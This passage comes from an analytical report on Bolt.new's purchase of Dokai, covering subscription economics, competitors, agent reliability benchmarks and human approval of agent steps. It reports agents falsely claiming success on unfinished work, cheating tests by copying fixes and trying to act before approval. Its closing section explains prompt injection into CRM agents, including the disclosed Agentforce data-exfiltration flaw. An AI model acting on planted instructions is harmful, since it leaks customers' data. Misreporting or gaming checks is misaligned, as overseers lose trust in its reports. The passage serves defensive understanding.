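The same freedom could lead the model to run forty lookups on the ownership of a company with nine employees. It might also research two similar companies in different ways and give them different scores, which defeats the purpose of a common rule. Agents can do strange things even with a task they completed the day before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Modiqo raises $3M in pre-seed funding to help AI agents learn* (2026), a report on a startup that tries to make their work repeatable. AppAgent-Claw uses no language model during replay because Song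 and colleagues consider repeated model calls too slow, costly and inconsistent for routine tasks.

For tiering, a mixture seems best. The firm can fix the order of the main stages, the scoring rule and how the agent saves its results, and let the model decide how to research each company within the limit of twelve lookups. Lagonsin describes agents that "plan and complete" multi-step work, which suggests that Dokai left at least some of the planning to the model, though it is unclear how much.

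### What could carry over to software builds

Stored state, retries, stopping rules, permissions and logs could all carry over to Bolt, and they address a known weakness of AI app builders. When Bolt announced its second version, it acknowledged that the first had suffered from endless error loops and projects that failed as they became too large or complex. Limiting repeated attempts and recording the fixes the agent has already tried would help with the loops.

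It would help less with collapsing projects, because the steps in a software build depend on each other much more than the accounts in a sales list. If the agent gets the bakery chain wrong, the other 499 companies are unaffected. If it designs the database badly in the third step of a build, the login page, search and payment form may all be faulty as a result, and the agent may not discover the mistake until the fortieth step. A planner for software has to track which parts depend on which, and return to the right place when one of them changes. Dokai's planner may have been able to do this, but sales lists would seldom have required it.

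Software is easier in other ways. An agent can run its program and see within seconds whether the page loads, while the payroll firm may wait months to learn whether a tier A company was worth calling. Bolt.new's saved versions also make mistakes easy to reverse before publication, whereas a salesperson may act on a wrong tier before anyone corrects it.

The scoring rules, the sources of company data and the methods for matching duplicate companies are specific to sales. Dokai's knowledge of how CRMs store and protect their records is only partly specific to sales, since it could also help Bolt.new connect to business systems.

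Dokai's abandoned first product might also be useful. Someone who wants an internal application often finds it easier to show how the work is done than to describe it in a chat box. If Bolt.new could watch the payroll manager check contracts for renewal, it might build a page that follows the same steps, much as Kanu does for its customers. Bolt.new has not announced such a feature, and it is unclear whether Dokai kept the technology after it moved into sales.

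## Why does Bolt.new want large companies as customers?

Dokai built its agents for the sales teams of large companies. Bolt.new started by selling to individuals who paid a few dollars a month, and it grew very fast that way. Within a year, Simons had concluded that too many of those customers were leaving.

### From near-closure to $40 million a year

Before Bolt.new, StackBlitz's annual recurring revenue (ARR) had stalled at $0.7 million. ARR is a company's current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate, so $1 million a month is an ARR of $12 million. By 2024 StackBlitz was weeks away from shutting down, according to Poyar's newsletter article *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months*, which draws on an interview with Simons.

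In June 2024 Simons tried Anthropic's new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and went back to the prototype he had shelved. He launched Bolt.new on 3 October with a single tweet. Contrary Research reports that Bolt.new added $60,000 of ARR that day and $80,000 the next. The only plan cost $9 a month, and customers began using up their allowance on the first day, so Simons worked through a weekend to set new prices. ARR reached $4 million in four weeks, $20 million in two or three months (accounts differ) and about $40 million by March 2025.

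Two venture capital firms, Emergence Capital and GV, led a $105.5 million funding round for StackBlitz in January 2025. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts the valuation at about $700 million. By December 2025, StackBlitz had raised $135 million in total.

The $40 million figure is more than a year and a half old, and no later one has surfaced. User counts are more recent. Bolt.new claimed 5 million in summer 2025, when Poyar reported it was adding more than a million a month. At that pace it would have had about 10 million by December, but Sacra gives just over 7 million. A post from mid-September 2026, which the news aggregator traeai reproduced, claimed more than 11 million. These totals presumably include many people who tried the service only once, so they are a poor guide to revenue.

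### The customers who left

Simons shifted the company's focus towards business customers in the third quarter of 2025. He explained why to Asplund in *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding*, an interview for Sacra. The interview is undated, but Asplund mentions the excitement about OpenClaw "over the last week or so", which puts it in early 2026.

The launch had brought in hundreds of thousands of customers, but the many who were working on side projects and personal applications cancelled quickly. Someone who has finished a website for a friend's wedding has little reason to keep paying, and can type the next idea into Lovable just as easily. "The switching cost is zero between all these things," Simons said of tools for throwaway prototypes. Teams that develop software for a living stayed much longer, as StackBlitz's earlier business customers had. Simons did not give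 a cancellation rate for either group.

Other app builders had the same problem. In about September 2025, the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported analysts' view that most users of these services had subscribed temporarily to try something fashionable. Heavy users cost some startups so much that they raised their prices, which slowed growth further. Simons said at the time that everyone in the business had a problem with customers leaving.

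In Asplund's interview, Simons gave two different figures for the share of revenue from business customers. He first said it was getting close to half and would certainly pass half within the year, but later said it was around 25% "today". Asplund's summary treats 25% as the share from large companies and 50% as a forecast for businesses of every size. Simons may have meant that, though he didn't quite say it. On either reading, most of Bolt.new's revenue still came from individuals in early 2026.

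Bolt.new sells first to the product managers and engineers who make a company's own software, often for outside customers. Sales and marketing staff tend to start using it afterwards, and Simons said of them, "That's not the beachhead we're going after." Some months later he bought Dokai, whose whole product was for sales teams. He may have changed his mind about whom to sell to first, but it seems more likely that he wanted Dokai's experience with agents and business systems than its market.

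Bolt.new also wants individuals as customers. In November 2026 its home page still advertised to entrepreneurs and small businesses as well as large companies. Simons described individual users partly as a way to reach large companies, because people try Bolt.new in their free time and then bring it to work.

### An example with 1,000 subscribers

Suppose Bolt.new signs up 1,000 individuals on its Pro plan at $25 a month and sells 1,000 employee accounts, or seats, on its Teams plan at $30 a month. Those were the list prices in early November 2026, according to the software directory page *Bolt.new Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*. Suppose also that each month 15% of the remaining individuals cancel and companies give up 2% of the remaining seats. These loss rates are invented. After a year, 142 individuals and 785 seats are left.

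The average customer stays for one month divided by the monthly loss rate. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running the service, mainly models and servers. Therefore:

gross profit per customer = monthly price × gross margin ÷ monthly loss rate

| | Individual | Team seat |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $25 | $30 |
| Monthly loss rate | 15% | 2% |
| Average stay | 6.7 months | 50 months |
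| Total paid | $167 | $1,500 |
| Gross profit at a 40% margin | $67 | $600 |
| Gross profit at a 70% margin | $117 | $1,050 |

The seat costs a fifth more per month but brings in nine times as much money. If Bolt.new spends $100 on advertising to win each individual customer, it loses money at the lower margin and barely makes any at the higher one. Winning a company costs far more than $100 because it can take salespeople, a trial and a security review, but Bolt.new can spread that cost over all the company's seats.

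Both margins in the table are estimates of Bolt.new's own margin. Sacra put it at roughly 40% in May 2025, and Simons told Asplund it was nearly 70% in early 2026. He gave much of the credit to WebContainers, which he said save the company millions of dollars a month in server costs. But Bolt.new already had WebContainers in May 2025, so they cannot explain the rise on their own. Simons also mentioned more efficient use of models and Bolt.new's own versions of open-source models, which are more likely causes, unless he and Sacra counted costs differently. He added that Bolt.new was profitable but soon would not be, because it planned to spend heavily on growth.

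The cost of models also varies widely between customers. A Pro subscriber pays $25 whether they use one million tokens or the full ten million. Contrary Research estimated in early 2025 that the full allowance cost $22.50 to $45, so Bolt.new would keep at most $2.50 from a subscriber who used it all, and could lose up to $20. A subscriber who used a tenth would cost at most $4.50. Model prices have changed since then, but with a flat price, light users still pay for heavy ones. If light users cancel first, the average cost of the remaining subscribers rises.

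With a large contract, Bolt.new can charge for usage separately. Sacra lists Bolt.new's price on AWS Marketplace as $100,000 for twelve months, plus $150 per seat and a charge for extra tokens. (Sacra gives that charge as one cent per token, but the unit must be larger, because a million tokens would otherwise cost $10,000.) The base price alone equals what 333 Pro subscribers pay in a year. At the loss rate in the example, it equals the total 600 of them would ever pay.

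### Selling through Microsoft

A large company can take months to approve a new supplier, which is one reason Bolt.new began selling through Amazon's marketplace and then, in May 2026, Microsoft's. A Microsoft customer can buy Bolt.new through its existing agreement. If the customer runs the finished applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, its security staff can manage sign-ins with Entra and run compliance checks with Defender, two Microsoft products they may already use.

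Bolt.new wrote much of its announcement in the future tense. The marketplace listing "will be available", and teams "will be able to" deploy to Azure. The announcement gives no dates for either and no sales target. Microsoft's only contribution to it is a quotation from a general manager.

Bolt.new's main evidence is a streaming application that Digital Virgo, a media technology company, built with it. According to the announcement, the work took three or four months instead of twelve, with one main architect instead of a team of four or five, and the application runs in 50 countries. The twelve months are presumably an estimate of how long the work would have taken without Bolt.new. Digital Virgo's chief technology officer also led the work himself, and few companies can assign their most senior engineer to a trial.

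Digital Virgo's seats grew from 50 to nearly 70 within a year. That is better evidence for Simons's argument, because a company that adds seats has found some continuing use for the service. At the Teams list price, 70 seats would bring in only about $25,000 a year, though Digital Virgo may pay a different rate.

The partnership also makes Bolt.new more dependent on a competitor. Sacra points out that Microsoft sells its own AI development tools, including GitHub Copilot, and would have a lot of power over Bolt.new's sales if it built a similar product for people who don't write code.

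### What the customer figures leave out

At the time of the acquisition, Bolt.new told Lagonsin that about half of its enterprise customers begin building applications before they sign a contract, and that the average customer deploys its first application within 34 days. Both figures suggest that companies find the service easy to adopt, but neither is well defined.

The first figure covers only companies that eventually signed. If 40 customers signed last quarter and 20 of them had started building beforehand, the figure is 50%, whether 30 or 3,000 other companies tried Bolt.new without signing. "Begin building" could mean a formal trial with company data or one product manager with a free account. Bolt.new also does not say how large a customer has to be to count as enterprise.

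It is unclear when the 34 days begin. If Bolt.new counts from the contract's signature, half of the customers had already started using the product by then. Counting from the first prompt would include the time lawyers spent on the contract. "Deploys" could mean releasing an application to thousands of customers or publishing a test page for four colleagues. It is also unclear whether the average includes companies that never deployed anything.

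An average can also hide a wide spread. If nine customers each take 10 days and one takes 250, the average is still 34 days. The median, the time by which half of the customers have deployed, would be more useful to a company deciding whether to sign.

Bolt.new can produce a simple application in minutes, so most of the 34 days probably go on access, testing and approval, which Dokai's staff might help with. But the case for business customers depends on whether they renew, and Bolt.new did not give a renewal rate. Simons told Asplund that he was worried about renewals. He recalled that companies bought almost any software on offer in 2021 and cut whatever they weren't using in 2022, and he thought the same could happen with AI.

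The claim that 75% of the Fortune 500 use Bolt.new is even weaker evidence about renewals. Lovable claims that about two-thirds of the same list use its service. Lovable's co-founder Fabian Hedin explains in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'* (Constantin, 2026) that this is often because employees found the tool themselves. If both claims are true, at least 200 of these companies use both services, and many of them probably haven't chosen either one at the company level.

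### The competitors

In spring 2025 Bolt.new and Lovable were about the same size, with Contrary Research putting ARR at $40 million for Bolt.new in March and for Lovable in April. By September 2026, according to Constantin, Lovable's revenue had reached $600 million. The month before, it had raised $400 million at a valuation of $13.3 billion, 19 times Bolt.new's last reported valuation. *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (Verna, 2026) put Lovable's ARR at over $600 million in November, with 1.2 million new projects a week. Verna runs growth at Lovable, so these are the company's own figures. Bolt.new's silence about its revenue doesn't prove that it stopped growing, but it would have had good reason to announce its revenue if it had kept pace with Lovable.

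Simons told Asplund that Lovable made its money mainly from consumers and that its name never came up when he was selling to companies. The user figures partly support him, since Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable* that 80% of the people who build with the product are non-technical. But a non-technical user can also be an accountant at a large company, and Constantin reports that Deutsche Telekom has built more than 2,000 applications with Lovable. Hedin described companies coming to Lovable to ask what to do with thousands of applications their staff had already made. Lovable then helps them set permissions and decide who may build what. None of this shows how much of Lovable's revenue comes from companies, so Simons may still have been right that most of it came from consumers.

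Lovable was also ahead on links to business systems. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) lists deeper integrations with Salesforce, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, and names the investment arms of Salesforce and HubSpot among Lovable's existing investors. On 15 September, four weeks before the Dokai deal, Lovable announced on its *Blog* that applications and agents built with Lovable could run in Salesforce and Slack, a workplace chat program. Lovable also plans for its product to do more work without being prompted, which is close to what Bolt.new wants from Dokai.

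The evidence on Replit is older and comes mostly from a competitor. In early 2026 Simons said he heard little about it in sales conversations and thought it was aimed more at developers than at product teams. He took Figma Make more seriously. Many product teams already use Figma's design software, and the company had revenue of $1.05 billion in 2025. Simons said Figma included Make with every licence, so a company that only wants quick prototypes may not want to pay for a second tool. He argued that engineers have to rebuild a Figma prototype from scratch, whereas Bolt.new can use a company's own components and produce code that goes into the real product.

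AI laboratories both supply Bolt.new and compete with it. According to *AI-native development platform*, Anthropic's marketplace listing for Bolt.new, Anthropic's model Claude does the reasoning and code generation behind each build. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, an agent for programmers, which Simons uses for detailed work. He called Bolt.new "an AI wrapper like all the others", meaning that its value comes from what it adds to someone else's model: an interface that a product manager can use without typing commands, knowledge of the company's design and code, and built-in services such as databases.

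That value shrinks if an AI lab makes its own agent as easy to use. Bolt.new has some protection from its model suppliers because it chooses the model for each task and has tried cheaper open-weight models in Bolt Forge. Cheaper models would improve its margin, but they wouldn't stop Anthropic from selling to the same companies.

CRM vendors compete for jobs that rely mainly on customer records. If the payroll firm wants an agent to write follow-up messages to prospects, it can buy one from Salesforce. Salesforce holds the customer records and already has rules for who may see them, so its agent needs no outside connection. Bolt.new has a better chance with jobs that involve several systems, such as building a page that combines contracts from the CRM with invoices from the accounting software and complaints from the support desk.

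### Would connections keep customers?

Bolt.new's best hope of keeping a company is to become part of its daily work, because an unused prototype costs nothing to replace. Suppose the payroll firm's renewals page reads live contracts from the CRM. Someone has matched the firm's own fields to the page, the security team has approved the access, and twelve account managers use the page every morning. To replace it, the firm would have to build a new page, repeat the approval and persuade the account managers to change their habits. That could easily cost more than a year's subscription.

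But competitors can make the same connections. MCP, the standard behind Bolt.new's connectors, is open, so a server that a CRM vendor writes for one AI service can also work with others. Sacra reports that Bolt.new itself relies on software from another company, Pica, to connect to more than 170 outside services, including HubSpot.

The orchestration layer may not be much harder to copy. A competitor could start from the code of OpenClaw, which is open source. Franzen reports that its August 2026 release added shared cloud sessions, auditing and safer handling of passwords and keys. Stronger models also need less of the software around them, since a model that rarely loses track of its task needs less help recovering. They still need permissions and a record of finished steps, but those parts are more standard.

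Competitors need longer to copy the work done inside each customer: matching fields, getting access approved and setting up the firm's own rules for when a contract is due. Dokai's staff may be valuable because they can do that work faster. But the result applies to only one customer, and such work would make it as hard for Bolt.new to win Lovable's customers as for Lovable to win Bolt.new's. Bolt.new has a reason to hurry because Lovable is already in use at Deutsche Telekom.

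Even a customer who keeps using the application may stop paying for Bolt.new. The company promises code that engineers can take over, and the Microsoft partnership lets customers run it on Azure. Once the renewals page works, the payroll firm could cancel its seats and leave the page running. An agent that checks the contracts every night and repairs the page when the CRM changes would be harder to cancel, because the firm would be paying for ongoing work. This may be the best commercial reason for buying Dokai, though Bolt.new has not given it.

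## Can agents do this work without a person checking?

According to Lagonsin, Dokai designed its orchestration layer to let agents finish multi-step work without human involvement. Dokai has not published a success rate, but tests of other agents give a rough idea of what was possible in 2026. The best agents made very few mistakes on short office tasks with clear instructions, but typically got a third to a half of tasks wrong when the work involved several systems and a company's own rules.

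### How small errors add up

Suppose the payroll firm's agent needs ten steps for each of its 500 accounts, such as finding the company's website, reading the employee count and saving the tier. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a failure in one step makes no other failure more likely, the chance that an account comes out right is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

If an agent handles 500 accounts, each account takes 10 steps, and each step succeeds 99% of the time, about 452 accounts come out right and 48 contain an error. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, about 299 accounts (60%) come out right. To get 495 right, the agent would need to succeed 99.9% of the time at every step.

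Some of these errors do no harm. For example, an employee count of 610 earns the same points as 640. Automatic checks can catch many of the others. If a check catches 80% of the 48 faulty accounts, the program puts 38 on hold and about 10 get through. The check will also hold some of the 452 correct accounts. If it holds 5% of them, that adds 23, so a person reviews 61 accounts instead of 500.

Real errors are not independent, partly because one fault can affect the whole list. If an agent misreads the scoring rule one night in ten, it could get all 500 accounts wrong that night and none wrong on the others. It would then average 50 errors a night, close to the 48 above. Some accounts are also difficult every time, for instance because two companies have almost the same name.

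Tests that repeat the same tasks show how much difficulty varies. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each one 20 times. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) ran 555 tasks involving customer records three times each. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 long tasks modelled on a payments company's work, also three times each.

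| Test | Model | Average success | Expected success in every run, if each task were equally hard | Actual success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, 3 runs | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 3 runs | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 23.0% | 40.0% |
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.03% | 47.5% |

Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half of the tasks 20 times in a row, which would almost never happen if its failures were random. The failures were concentrated in the other tasks. A business could leave the reliable jobs to an agent once it knew which ones they were. But running a difficult job again often won't help, and a check that uses the same model may repeat the original mistake. The 80% in the example is plausible only if the check uses different evidence, such as the company's web address or head office.

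### Tests on office work and customer records

Older results were poor. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) reported that leading agents completed about 58% of CRM tasks when the request came in a single message, and about 35% when they had to gather information over several messages. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a simulated workplace where they browsed the web, wrote code and messaged colleagues. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks without help. We found no 2026 score for either test, and agents have improved too much since then for the old scores to show what they can do now.

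*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) measured how much agents have improved by repeating a test from 2024. The test has 690 tasks in a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, a project board, website statistics and a CRM with 200 customers. In 2024 the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%. Harmful actions, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%.

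Part of that gain is not real progress, because Styles and Miller corrected faults in the test, which alone raised GPT-4's score by eight points. The tasks and answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. The tasks are also short, averaging two steps according to *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026). An agent that completes 97.7% of two-step tasks would, at the same success rate per step, complete about 89% of ten-step tasks.

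Many of the search tools in the test return at most five results, and models still sometimes assume there are no others. This could easily affect a sales team. An agent searching the payroll firm's CRM for duplicates of a company could miss a sixth record in the same way.

Banerjee and colleagues, who work at Salesforce, graded their tasks more strictly. Another model simulates the customer, and the agent passes only if it meets every condition set for the task. These conditions can include taking the right actions in the right order, leaving the right final records and changing nothing else. In the first run of the test, in October 2026, 16 systems scored between 64.3% and 83.6%.

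In one failure, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was fine and it had used the right tools, but the customer received 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The payroll firm's agent would make the same kind of mistake if it created a reminder twice after a lost connection. Grading only the replies would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points for the four systems Banerjee and colleagues examined this way.

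GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 18 sales tasks in that run. This is encouraging, but an agent that fails one task in ten would still pass 18 in a row about 15% of the time.

### A test with nobody to ask

The test closest to Dokai's claim comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents that receive one instruction and then work alone, unable to ask questions. The tasks use 47 simulated applications in six areas of business, including sales. The score depends only on the final state of the records.

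Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example from sales. The agent learns that a deal with Meridian Corp has closed, and has to mark it as won and notify the right team. The CRM contains deals with three companies called Meridian. One spreadsheet lists an old and a new exchange rate, and another lists an old and a new tier for the customer. The rule for whom to notify is in an email that the instruction doesn't quote. The agent has to convert €120,000 at the newer rate of 1.30 to get $156,000, write to the executive team, and alert the support team because the customer's parent company has an urgent complaint open. If it gets any of this wrong, it fails the whole task.

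In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks across all six areas. By early December Gemini 4 Neon had reached 59.0% in sales, and the top score in any area was 68%. Zapier may have corrected some tasks in between, but progress was clearly fast, so the date of Dokai's claim matters. An agent that nobody could have trusted with this work in spring might have completed more than half of it by the end of the year, mostly because of a better model.

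Agents score much higher when they get partial credit. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) introduced an independent version of the test that measures the share of each task's objectives an agent completes without breaking a business rule. The best score in July was 48.6%. By late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Neon had reached 79.3%, or 94% if broken rules are ignored. An agent can therefore complete 94% of the objectives and still leave something wrong in a third or more of the tasks.

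Shepard and Salimans deliberately made the tasks hard by adding irrelevant data, similar names and rules that override others, so agents should do better on a company's ordinary work. On a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, even Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored 97%.

### Long lists

Sorting 500 accounts into tiers is harder than sorting each one separately, because the agent also has to keep track of the list. Shepard and Salimans found that models given 12 emails or 8 leads often processed only some of them and then reported as if they had finished. In their April test, 72% of Claude Opus's failed tasks ended with a false report of success, as did 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's.

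*OS-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on very long, repetitive computer tasks. The best agent, GPT-5.4, completed 11.5% of them from start to finish, every other agent completed less than 3%, and people completed 82.6%. These agents worked through a computer's screen, which is harder than reading and changing records directly, and stronger models have come out since. A tired sales assistant also makes mistakes after hundreds of accounts, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to replace one, but its errors need to be about as rare and as easy to find as the assistant's.

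A stored table of accounts, as in the tiering example, would show that a list was unfinished even if the model reported it as complete. But small failures could still add up within each task. In one group of document tasks in *SkillHorizon* (2026), a DeepSeek model met 97.8% of the individual goals but completed only 76% of the tasks.

### How much the surrounding software helps

The results above come mostly from general-purpose setups. Dokai built its software for one kind of work, so its agents might have done better with the same models.

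To confirm that their tasks were solvable, Shepard and Salimans wrote hints that told the agent which functions to call and gave clues about what information to supply. Even small models scored around 80 to 100% with these hints, while Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% without them. Limiting the agent to the tools it needed also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 9.6% to 14.3%.

Malay and colleagues at ServiceNow, a business software company, found something similar with 1,150 tasks in areas such as customer service, human resources and email. The best model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4%. Giving models a plan written by a human expert raised their scores by 14 to 35 percentage points. Adding irrelevant tools made almost no difference. Splitting a task among several agents did not close the gap and sometimes made the results worse, because later steps depended heavily on earlier ones.

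Knowing the right steps therefore seems to matter more than elaborate software to run them. Dokai's agents could plausibly have been reliable at researching and ranking sales prospects if its engineers had worked out in detail how a sales team does it. If they left most of the planning to the model, the results were probably closer to the general scores.

An unattended agent also has to recognise when to stop. Malay and colleagues included 30 tasks that were impossible, for example because a company rule forbade them. The best model refused cleanly only 53.9% of the time. Scores on the feasible tasks have risen since March. In early December, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, an independent version of the test, with 51.1%.

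Missing information is another difficulty. In the payments test, Zhao and colleagues normally made the agent ask a simulated customer for facts such as deadlines and preferences. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 43.3% of the tasks that way. It completed 50% when it received the right company documents at the start, and 70% when it received all the customer's facts instead. An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, so the payroll firm would have to write down what its sales staff know, such as a promise not to call a customer before January.

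### Evidence from companies

A test also can't show what happens over months of use, when staff rename fields in the CRM and suppliers change their websites. Better evidence would be the share of jobs agents finished at real companies, the number staff had to correct, and the number of projects the companies abandoned. Neither Dokai nor Bolt.new has published any of these figures.

Other vendors' figures don't measure how often a person had to fix the agent's work. Salesforce's figure of a million sales actions a month measures volume, and Skan AI's figure of a 32% saving at a bank measures cost. Even an unreliable agent can save a company money for a while if its errors take months to appear.

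The closest available evidence compares agents with paid professionals on whole projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Claude Fable 5 met that standard in 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 in 8.3% and GPT-5.5 in 6.3%. When the test launched, the best agent met it in 2.5%.

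Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the short office tasks but scored 15.8% on the professional projects. The gap is partly because the projects were held to a higher standard, since a project can be usable and still be worse than a professional's, and partly because they were bigger jobs. Updating 500 records by a written rule is much closer to the short tasks, so the 15.8% probably understates how well the model would do Dokai's work.

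### Long software builds

Bolt.new also plans to use Dokai's technology for longer and more complex software builds. Agents are already good at small web programming tasks. In September, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported on the website of Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, that Claude Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts at 21 tasks. The median attempt took 5.4 minutes.

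Agents score lower on harder tasks. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests them on visual software engineering, where they must also use the program they are working on. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 59.9% of tasks across four areas. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* includes a test of work at the level of a senior engineer. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest "tasteful solve rate" on that test, at 39.3%. This measure presumably rewards good code as well as working code.

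These scores are for tasks that were difficult but not long. In *CUA-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra needed only 7.2 minutes of work for each success. The three tests didn't use Bolt.new's agents, and they don't show what would happen if one of those agents spent a night building a hotel booking system.

Suppose a build has 40 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. The chance of a good result is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The same error rate that spoiled one account in ten in the sales list would completely spoil about a third of these builds. If automatic tests catch 80% of the errors as they occur, and the agent repairs every error caught, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2% and the chance of a good result rises to about 92%.

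Immediate testing is therefore more useful for a software build than for a sales list, provided the tests measure the right thing. Snorkel AI removed five tasks from its score after it detected consistent cheating, such as copying the fix from a newer release of a software package. An agent working on the payroll firm's renewals page could also pass a test without fixing the page, for example by hiding the contracts that cause the error.

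### When a person should approve a step

A person's approval is most useful before a step that is hard to undo, expensive, or visible to outsiders. Merging two customer records is hard to undo, and buying data on 10,000 companies is expensive. If an agent emails the bakery chain the wrong price, the customer may accept it before anyone notices the mistake. Approval is less useful before an agent saves a tier, because saving it costs little, outsiders don't see it, and the sales manager can change it back.

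The value of a review depends on how often the agent is wrong, what a mistake costs and how often the reviewer would notice it:

saving per review = error rate × cost of an error × share of errors the reviewer catches

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of the agent's emails contain a serious mistake, each mistake costs $500 on average, and the manager catches half of them. Reviewing an email then saves $5 on average. If a review takes a minute of the manager's time, worth about $1, the firm should review every email. A wrong tier might cost only a wasted call, say $10. At the same error and detection rates, reviewing a tier saves an average of 10 cents and costs $1, so the firm shouldn't review every tier.

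The main objection to human approval is that it removes the saving from using an agent. At a minute each, 500 approvals take more than eight hours. One full run of the 555 CRM tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $16.12, or about three cents a task, so a minute of a reviewer's time could easily cost thirty times as much as the work under review. An agent that needs approval overnight also has to wait until someone arrives, although a good orchestration layer would carry on with the other accounts.

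Constant approval can also become a formality. If automatic checks leave 10 errors among about 440 accounts, a manager would see dozens of correct accounts between errors and might soon click "approve" without reading. The review would then still take time but catch almost nothing. In the email example, reviewing stops being worthwhile once the manager notices fewer than one in ten of the mistakes. The prediction that managers will stop reading comes from ordinary experience, and there are no figures for Dokai's agents, but it is a good reason to ask for fewer approvals.

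The firm can send the manager only the 61 accounts that the checks stopped, which would take about two hours at two minutes each. It can also have the manager look at a random 20 accounts before the agent saves anything. If the agent had misread the scoring rule and got all 500 wrong, the manager would see the mistake in the first account. If 48 errors were scattered through the list, the sample would include at least one about 87% of the time. Sampling is much less likely to catch the few errors that remain after a good check, so it can't replace approval for emails or merged records.

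The approval screen should also show the manager the old and new values in the record, or the exact email and its recipient. The agent's own summary is a poor basis for approval because models often report success when they have failed.

Zhao and colleagues add that approval has to cover the specific operation and its terms, come from someone with the authority to give it, and come before the agent acts. If the manager approves an offer of $25 per employee and the agent then finds a discount rule and changes the offer to $22, the agent needs a new approval. The software has to enforce this, because a model might not wait. In the payments test, Qwen3.8-27B tried to act before approval eight times in runs that otherwise reached their goal, and the system had to reject those attempts.

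By this standard, Dokai chose fairly suitable work for unsupervised agents, since most of it stays inside the company and staff can correct it later. "No person in the loop" may also have meant only that nobody approved each step, and that a sales manager still checked the results in the morning. For Bolt.new, the equivalent would be to let an agent build and test the renewals page overnight, but have a person try it before the agent publishes it or connects it to live contracts.

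## What can go wrong when agents reach customer records?

Bolt.new's plan for Dokai combines two risks. An agent with access to a CRM can leak or damage customer records if an outsider misleads it. An application written by AI can show those records to the wrong people, even when no agent is running. The payroll firm would face both risks if an agent kept its renewals page up to date from the CRM.

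### Planted instructions

To research the bakery chain, an agent reads the chain's website, news articles and old notes in the CRM. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in such material, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, with no dependable marker of which parts to follow. Databases have a similar weakness, but programmers can avoid it by sending the command and the data separately.

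If an agent can read private data, takes in text from outsiders and can send information out, an attacker can plant text that makes it collect the firm's customer list and pass it on. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but a sales agent tends to need all of them. It reads the CRM, searches the web, and sends emails or opens web addresses. Even without web search, it would read text from strangers in the CRM, where companies store enquiries from their website forms.

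In September 2025, Noma Security, a company that tests AI systems, disclosed a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents. An outsider could hide instructions in an enquiry form, and when an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent could send CRM data to an outside address. Salesforce restricted where data could go, but its list of trusted addresses included a web domain whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could have bought it. Salesforce secured the domain and began blocking its agents from sending data to addresses outside a trusted list. These changes stopped data from being sent out this way, but they did not stop an agent from mistaking planted text for an instruction.

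Other defences try to prevent the mistake itself, for example by training the model to ignore planted instructions or by screening text before the model reads it. Their developers report strong protection, but according to *AutoDojo* (2026), which introduces a test of such defences, most measured it against a fixed set of attacks written by people. A real attacker can keep rewriting an attack until it works, so *AutoDojo* generates new attacks for each agent and defence. A success rate from a fixed test is therefore likely to overstate the protection.

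A defence that stops 99% of attempts may not be enough. If each attempt is independent and an attacker submits the payroll firm's enquiry form 300 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An agent that got 99% of accounts right would be useful, because its ordinary errors aren't aimed at the most valuable records, as an attacker's attempts can be.

*AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeed considerably more often when the user's request is vague. A request like "Find the number of employees at this company" should therefore be safer than "look into this company and do whatever is needed". This is a concern for a product that promises agents that can plan their own work.

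### An agent that may change two fields

Since no defence stops every attack, the firm also has to limit what a misled agent can do. For example, it could let the agent read all 500 accounts but change only the tier and the employee count. The CRM should enforce this limit, because planted text could override an instruction to the model.

The agent also needs its own CRM account. If it used the sales manager's login, it could do anything the manager can, perhaps including exporting the customer list or deleting records, and the CRM's history would list its changes under the manager's name. With a separate account, the firm can tell which of them made each change and can switch the agent off without locking the manager out.

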